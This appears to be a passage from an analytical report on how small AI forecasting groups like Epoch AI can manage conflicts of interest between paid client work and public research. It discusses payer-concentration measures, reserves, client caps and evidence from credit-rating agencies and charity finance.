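A small forecasting group may have only one or two people who understand a subject, so it may not be able to separate paid work from public research as a large bank can, by putting its analysts on another floor. Epoch AI has offered clients calls with a senior analyst matched to their question, so the people who advise its clients probably often also write its public reports.

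A group that covers five subjects and wants two researchers on each, so that they can check each other's work, needs ten researchers. If it had separate teams for paid and public work, it would need 20, nearly as many as Epoch's whole staff in 2025, before hiring anyone to manage them or run the website.

Moving paid work into a separate company doesn't solve this problem if the company borrows the charity's researchers, who will still know the clients. It works better if the company has its own experts, as Good Judgment does. A charity that shares its work with such a company should also charge for it. Sevilla has said Epoch might negotiate a fair price with staff who want to make money from work they did there, and the same approach would suit a company the charity owned.

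FINRA exempts firms that do very little investment banking from some of its rules, but they still have to follow key rules on information barriers, seeking business and analysts' pay. This suggests which rules a small group should keep.

A group of 20 people could separate paid work from public research by having one person, who writes no reports, handle prices, contracts and clients' comments. When researchers need to discuss technical details with a client, this person could join the call and take notes, much like the banks' chaperones. They could also pass on some questions without naming the client. An analyst asked how quickly memory production can grow doesn't need to know whether a regulator or a hedge fund wants the answer. Withholding the client's name wouldn't work for an evaluation of the client's own model.

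The AI news outlet Transformer says in its *Editorial standards and ethics* that its funders have no part in choosing stories and don't review them. A forecasting group can apply this rule to its public research, but not to commissioned work, because the client is paying for an answer to its own question.

In a small office, a rule against basing pay on sales is hard to follow, because everyone knows who did the work on a $400,000 contract. Managers can at least leave clients' opinions out of performance reviews and base promotions on the quality of the research.

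Fixing the method in advance is probably the best protection against the kind of tilt in the electricity example. A colleague who doesn't know the client could settle the five assumptions before anyone calculates the total. The researchers should also write down their best guess before they start. A reviewer from outside the project, like those RAND uses, could then check the arithmetic and any later changes to the assumptions. Two small groups could review each other's paid work if their contracts allowed it and they weren't competing for the same client.

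A cap on income from one client would limit how much the group could lose by disappointing that client. But its effect depends heavily on whether the cap is a share of sales or of all the money the group raises. If Epoch's sales were about $350,000 in 2025, a $200,000 commission would have been 57% of its sales but only 2% of the money it raised. Losing that client would hardly have threatened Epoch, so a cap based on sales would have been needlessly strict.

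A cap of 10% of Epoch's $5 million budget would let one client pay up to $500,000 a year, roughly the cost of two employees. If the same two people did all that client's work, they would have good reason to worry about losing the client, even though Epoch could manage without it. The group should also limit how much of anyone's time a single client pays for, perhaps to half. The $400,000 memory study would just meet both limits, at 8% of the budget and half a year's work for each of two researchers.

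Managers will be most tempted to make exceptions when money is short. Epoch's director is one of its four board members, according to Epoch AI's report on 2025, so requests to exceed a cap could go to the board members who don't work at Epoch. Epoch could also publish how many requests they approved each year.

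## Whether earned income makes a group more independent than grants

Internal rules protect a group's conclusions only if the group could survive losing a payer upset by those conclusions. This suggests defining a group as independent if it can publish a finding that its largest payer dislikes and still survive. The definition applies equally to donors and clients, and outsiders can check much of it from a group's accounts.

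### Three measures of independence

A group that has signed away its right to publish is not independent, however much money it has. If a group has kept that right, three numbers help to show whether it could survive losing a payer: the largest payer's share of its income, the sum of the squares of all its payers' shares, and the number of months its reserves would last.

Two other professions set limits on the largest payer's share. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2021) bars a credit rating agency from issuing a rating at a client's request if that client supplied 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the previous financial year. Under the accountants' code in ICAEW's *Fees charged to audit clients*, if a listed company or a bank pays more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years running, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the audit before releasing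 it. After five such years, the firm normally has to give up the client.

Regulators enforce such limits. According to SEC Actions' *Ratings Firm Egan-Jones Sanctioned by SEC*, the rating agency Egan-Jones sought business from a client in 2017 even though it knew the client's payments might exceed the 10% limit. It labelled the excess, $538,000, as refundable, but the SEC still counted the money toward the limit.

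The sum of squared shares takes the other payers into account as well. If the payers' shares of income are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, it is

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + …

*H* is 1 for a single payer and 0.2 for five equal payers. Dividing 1 by *H* gives the number of equal payers that would produce the same concentration. Researchers who study charities often apply this measure to types of income, such as gifts and fees. A group funded only by one donor and a group funded only by a hundred donors would then both score 1, so it is better to count each payer separately.

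A group's months of reserves are the savings it may spend freely, divided by its monthly spending. If a group with *R* months of reserves spends all its income and then loses payers who supplied a share *L* of that income, its reserves will last *R*/*L* months. With six months of reserves, a group can maintain its spending for 30 months after losing a payer that supplied 20% of its income, but for just over six months after losing one that supplied 96%.

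### Epoch's donors in November 2026

Epoch AI lists about $50.1 million in donations with stated amounts, of which Coefficient Giving supplied about $47.8 million, or 96%. The sum of the donors' squared shares, a measure of concentration, is 0.91, equivalent to 1.1 donors giving equal amounts.

| Year | Listed donations | Share from Coefficient Giving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | $2.0 million | 100% |
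| 2023 | $7.2 million | 99% |
| 2024 | $4.2 million | 98% |
| 2025 | $10.0 million | 86% |
| 2026, to November | $26.7 million | 98% |

Epoch found several new donors in 2025, but the October 2026 grant of $22.7 million was more than ten times the total the other listed donors had given since 2022.

Epoch doesn't publish what its clients pay, so outsiders can't calculate its full mix of income. But even if clients had paid $10 million since 2022, Coefficient Giving would still have supplied about 80% of the total.

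The limits for rating agencies and auditors are meant for firms that judge whoever pays them, so they suit Epoch AI's income from AI companies, whose models it tests, better than its grants from Coefficient Giving, which it doesn't evaluate. Epoch's *2024 Impact Report* says it raised $7 million that year, $2.8 million more than the donations it lists for 2024. Gifts that Epoch now dates to January 2025 may explain some of the gap. Client fees may explain much of the rest, since Epoch was building FrontierMath for OpenAI then. If OpenAI paid at least $700,000 in 2024, about $2,300 for each of the 300 problems it commissioned, it supplied at least 10% of the money Epoch raised that year, while Epoch was testing its models. Epoch could settle this by publishing how much each client paid.

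Epoch's reserves are also uncertain. The 2024 tax return that Siviq reproduces leaves out Epoch's main operation, so the annual reports are more useful. They imply a surplus of about $4 million in 2024 and, based on Epoch AI's figures, $5.3 million in 2025.

Suppose Epoch's spending grew by 70% again in 2026, to $8.5 million. If none of the October grant had arrived by the end of the year, Epoch would have about $4.8 million left, enough for seven months. If Coefficient Giving had paid the whole grant at once, Epoch would have $27.5 million, enough for more than three years. These estimates leave out client fees in 2026, investment gains and any savings from before 2024, and include some money that donors earmarked for particular projects.

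The October grant raised Coefficient Giving's share of listed donations from 92% to 96%, which made Epoch look more dependent. But it may also have given Epoch much more time to survive without Coefficient Giving. A donor can't threaten to withhold money it has already paid, unless the grant agreement lets it ask for a refund. A group that can't find a second large donor can therefore become more independent by persuading the first to pay several years in advance.

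### Payers who dislike the same finding

A group that gets 20% of its income from each of five AI companies could upset all five with one report that AI progress is slowing sharply, because they all raise money on the expectation of rapid progress. The group's income would still look diverse by the first two measures.

If each of the five companies had a 20% chance of leaving after such a report and decided independently, the group would have about a 6% chance of losing three or more of them. If all five reacted the same way, the chance would be 20%.

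The table compares four imaginary groups, each with nine months of reserves. The assumptions are that any payer who dislikes a finding stops paying, and that companies of the same kind dislike the same findings.

| Sources of income | Sum of squared shares | Most income one finding could cost | How long reserves would last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One donor at 96%, four at 1% | 0.92 | 96% | 9 months |
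| Five AI companies at 20% | 0.20 | 100% | 9 months |
| One donor at 50%, ten unrelated clients at 5% | 0.28 | 50% | 18 months |
| One donor at 40%; two AI companies, two investors and two government departments at 10% each | 0.22 | 40% | 23 months |

The group with five AI companies as clients has the least concentrated income of the four, measured by the sum of squared shares, but it could lose all its income over one report. The group with mixed clients would survive more than twice as long in its worst case, which is either losing its donor or publishing a finding that upsets both the AI companies and the investors.

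Even this group may be less safe than it looks, because its donor and its clients might react to the same report. A donor who funds work on AI risk has less reason to do so if advanced AI turns out to be decades away. If the donor, the AI companies and the investors all left, the group would lose 80% of its income and its reserves would last 11 months.

Epoch's main donor is in roughly this position. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving told Epoch that the expected arrival date of advanced AI is a key question for Coefficient's AI grantmaking strategy. The donor therefore has good reason to want accurate forecasts. But Epoch's staff also know that a forecast of a much later date could lead even a fair-minded donor to spend less on AI, including on Epoch.

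A group can check for such overlaps before it publishes a finding by adding up the shares of its income that come from payers who might dislike the finding.

| Payer | A finding it might dislike | What it could withdraw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Donor concerned about AI risk | Advanced AI is decades away | General support, often for several years |
| AI company | Its new model is weaker or more dangerous than it seemed | Fees and early access to models |
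| Government department | A policy it has announced won't work | Contracts and confidential data |
| Investor | The shares it owns are overpriced | A retainer |
| Power company | AI will need less electricity than expected | Fees and technical advice |

A group has some protection if its clients would dislike different findings, as a government that wants to regulate AI and a company that wants to avoid regulation usually would. Ten clients from one industry provide much less protection, and even clients from different industries can dislike the same finding. For example, power companies and AI companies might both dislike a forecast of slow growth in data centres.

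### The case for earned income

Income from clients makes a group less vulnerable to the loss of any one payer. It also gives the group some protection if a donor changes strategy. A donor's change of strategy can affect several groups at once, as when Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund in March 2026.

A group that relies on one large funder would need a lot of contract work to become much less dependent on it. Coefficient Giving supplied about 83% of the $10.3 million that Epoch raised in 2025. To reduce that share to half, Epoch would have needed another $6.8 million from other sources, or about 40 commissions at $170,000 each. If each commission took two researchers three months, they would have occupied 20 people for a year, almost Epoch's whole staff. RAND has a much broader mix of income, but that mix took decades to build.

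Sales also test whether a group's work is useful, though a client may be paying for a favourable conclusion or a respected name rather than accurate advice. Donors can test usefulness too, as Coefficient Giving does when it uses Epoch's numbers in its own analysis.

The third argument is that a group with clients has less need to share a donor's view of the world. Epoch says its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will be good for the world and that it takes no side as an organisation. But two of the four board members named in its report on 2025, Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, used to work for Coefficient Giving. The field is small, so this may only reflect where the experts worked. The shared background also means that a mistaken assumption common at the donor could easily go unchallenged at Epoch.

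Earned income doesn't completely solve this problem, because clients have commercial interests as well as opinions. A good report might change the mind of a donor who believes AI is dangerous, but a company with a model to sell will still want to sell it, regardless of the report's findings.

### The case for grants

Researchers with a grant normally own their results without having to negotiate for them. The strongest counterargument is that they still need money for next year's salaries, and a donor who can't block a report can still decline to renew the grant.

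Donors can also steer research by earmarking their money, but Coefficient Giving has done little of this at Epoch. About 7% of its listed donations are for a stated purpose, such as the data centre tracker or computing costs, compared with about 21% for the other donors with stated amounts. If this pattern held, replacing Coefficient Giving with many smaller donors would make Epoch less dependent on any one donor but give it less freedom to choose its questions.

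Grants also tend to produce public work, because a donor usually has no competitors to keep it from. But donors funded FRI while it gave confidential advice to AI companies and officials, and Google DeepMind paid for a public report.

The last argument is that a donor doesn't sell the products being forecast. Coefficient Giving's staff, for example, don't earn bonuses if a model scores well on FrontierMath. But a foundation may have programmes that it badly wants to succeed. Metcalf found that foundations often tied the research they commissioned to such programmes and had little commitment to evaluating them objectively. He considered foundations "potentially as risky as other private clients" for researchers' control over publication.

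Metcalf's warning applies to contracts, not ordinary grants, so general support for Epoch is less of a concern than a commission from the same donor would be. Suppose Coefficient Giving hired FRI to forecast how much one of its own AI safety programmes would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. FRI would be judging its main donor's work, and a low estimate might embarrass the people who decide on its next grant. However, Metcalf's view rests on one firm's experience in the 1990s, and RAND's critical study of the Gates Foundation's teaching programme shows that a foundation can fund research and let the researchers publish unfavourable findings.

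### Standard & Poor's and the switch of 1974

Credit rating agencies provide some of the best evidence on whether the source of payment changes a published judgement. They grade how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, and two agencies often grade the same bond. Until July 1974, Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who used its ratings. It then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done since 1970.

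*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's ratings with Moody's before and after S&P began charging issuers. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P to the same bonds. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A stronger economy can't easily explain this, because it should have raised both agencies' ratings.

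The study covers bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. In a summary for Harvard's corporate governance forum, Jiang and colleagues wrote that S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. The higher ratings reduced the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in larger fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had decided that its old standards were too strict, ratings for the other bonds should have risen too.

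The comparison doesn't show which ratings were right. Sam Bonsall's *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that the higher ratings contained better information, because a company is more willing to share private facts with an agency it has a contract with. He found that the default predictions of agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely relative to those of agencies paid by investors. The issuer-paid agencies' more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits.

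Bonsall later co-wrote another study defending these agencies. He told Penn State, his university, that they act responsibly "because they have a reputation to maintain".

Both accounts could be partly right. Better information could make ratings more accurate overall while the most valuable clients still got favourable treatment. Bonsall's explanation does not account for the link to fees as well, unless the companies that paid the most also shared the most information.

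Paid evaluations of AI models are the closest equivalent to credit ratings, because the client is buying a judgement of its own product and may supply information that nobody else has. xAI sent Epoch its model's solutions to hard problems, which made the evaluation more informative but also gave xAI some influence over the evidence. The findings on credit ratings apply less well to a forecast of AI's effects in 2040, because investors can check ratings against defaults within a few years, much sooner than anyone could check the forecast.

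The rating studies also compare two kinds of customer, issuers and investors. They show that a change of payer can change a judgement, but not that a donor would have been a better payer than issuers or investors, because neither agency was funded by grants.

### Small fees and investors' bets

Evidence from India suggests that even a very small client can get favourable treatment. In 2010 India's financial regulator required rating agencies to disclose what share of each client's payments was for other services, such as consulting. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2015) used these disclosures to compare ratings that different agencies gave the same company in the same year. An agency that also sold the company other services rated it about 0.3 notches higher, where one notch is the step from A to A+.

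The better ratings don't seem to have been deserved. Among companies with the same rating, those that bought other services from the agency were about one percentage point more likely to default within a year, compared with an average default rate of 3.8%. If the extra work had helped the agency find hidden strengths, these companies should have defaulted less often.

At the two agencies that disclosed amounts, the average buyer's spending on other services was 0.02% of the agency's revenue, and no company supplied more than 0.9% of revenue in total. A 10% cap on any one client's share would therefore have allowed all these payments. This strengthens the case for also limiting how much of each employee's time one client pays for.

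Epoch is in a similar position to the Indian rating agencies when it publishes free rankings of AI models and sells other work to the companies that make them. But a score on a mathematics test leaves less room for favours than a credit rating does, since most answers are either right or wrong. Written evaluations leave more room than test scores do. The bias in the Indian ratings was also fairly small, and Baghai and Becker couldn't rule out that companies bought consulting from agencies that already favoured them, though they thought it implausible.

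Charging investors instead doesn't remove the conflict of interest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment by Leo Tang, Marietta Peytcheva and Pei Li in which business students acted as rating analysts. The students received the output of a credit model and learned whether an important client had bet on or against the company. They gave higher ratings when the client had bet on the company than when it had bet against it.

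The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated enough to scrutinise the rating. The experiment drew partly on research into accountability by Philip Tetlock, now FRI's chief scientist. Its result is a reason to prefer public forecasts to private advice, because a client's competitors and critics can examine only what a group publishes. Students may behave differently from professionals with a reputation to protect, so the experiment is better evidence that this bias exists than of how large it would be in a forecasting group.

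Rating agencies sometimes learn about their clients' bets. In 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones, a rating agency that investors paid, for falsely stating that it didn't know whether its subscribers held long or short positions. Its staff knew some of these positions, and at least three times the information reached Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst. A forecasting group that sells to investors should keep this information away from the people who make the forecasts.

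### Sales, mission and donations at charities

Selling services might also draw a charity away from its purpose. *Breaking Good?* (Meyer, 2025) reviews three decades of research on charities that adopted business methods. Early writers warned of mission drift and bureaucracy, while later ones paid more attention to how particular practices differed.

A charity's programme outcomes seem to be related to what it sells. Levine Daniel and Kim (2018), in *The scale of mission-embeddedness as a nonprofit revenue classification tool*, studied 2,000 arts and culture organisations from 2004 to 2012. Income closely connected with the mission was associated with better programme outcomes, and unrelated income with worse ones. For a theatre, ticket sales would be closely connected with the mission, but renting out a car park would not.

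By this standard, a commission to research AI's electricity use suits Epoch much better than general business consulting would. But the study can't show that the sales caused the better outcomes, since good management may improve a theatre's outcomes and also sell more tickets. A programme's success also doesn't show that research is honest.

Commercial income may also displace donations. Research on charities has produced mixed results, but on average commercial income seems to reduce donations slightly. Lee, Lu and Shon (2021) studied US arts organisations between 2008 and 2016 and found that donations rose with commercial income up to a point, then fell as it increased further. Some sales may convince donors that an organisation is competent, while too many may make it look like a business that doesn't need gifts.

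Even a small loss of donations matters. At a 30% margin, $1 million of private commissions leaves only $300,000 for free research, and a third of that would be lost if donors responded by giving $100,000 less.

These averages are a poor guide to Epoch's case, because one donor's decision matters more to Epoch than the reactions of all the others. Coefficient Giving could treat growing sales as evidence of Epoch's value or as a reason to give less. There is no sign so far that sales have reduced grants, since Epoch's largest grant came the year after it reported 13 paid projects and consultations. But Coefficient Giving might have given even more if Epoch had sold nothing.

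Earned income could at least make a group's finances steadier. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket* reports that charities that relied mainly on donations had more volatile finances, although an organisation's size mattered more than the variety of its income. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health?* describes the advantages and disadvantages of diversification as about even.

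One disadvantage for a small group is the cost of winning and managing each new source of money. If a group of 20 had one person finding clients and another handling contracts, a tenth of its staff would be doing this work. At Epoch's 2025 cost per employee, those two people would cost about $480,000 a year. Saving that money instead would add more than a month of reserves each year, which would help the group survive losing any payer, including its main donor.
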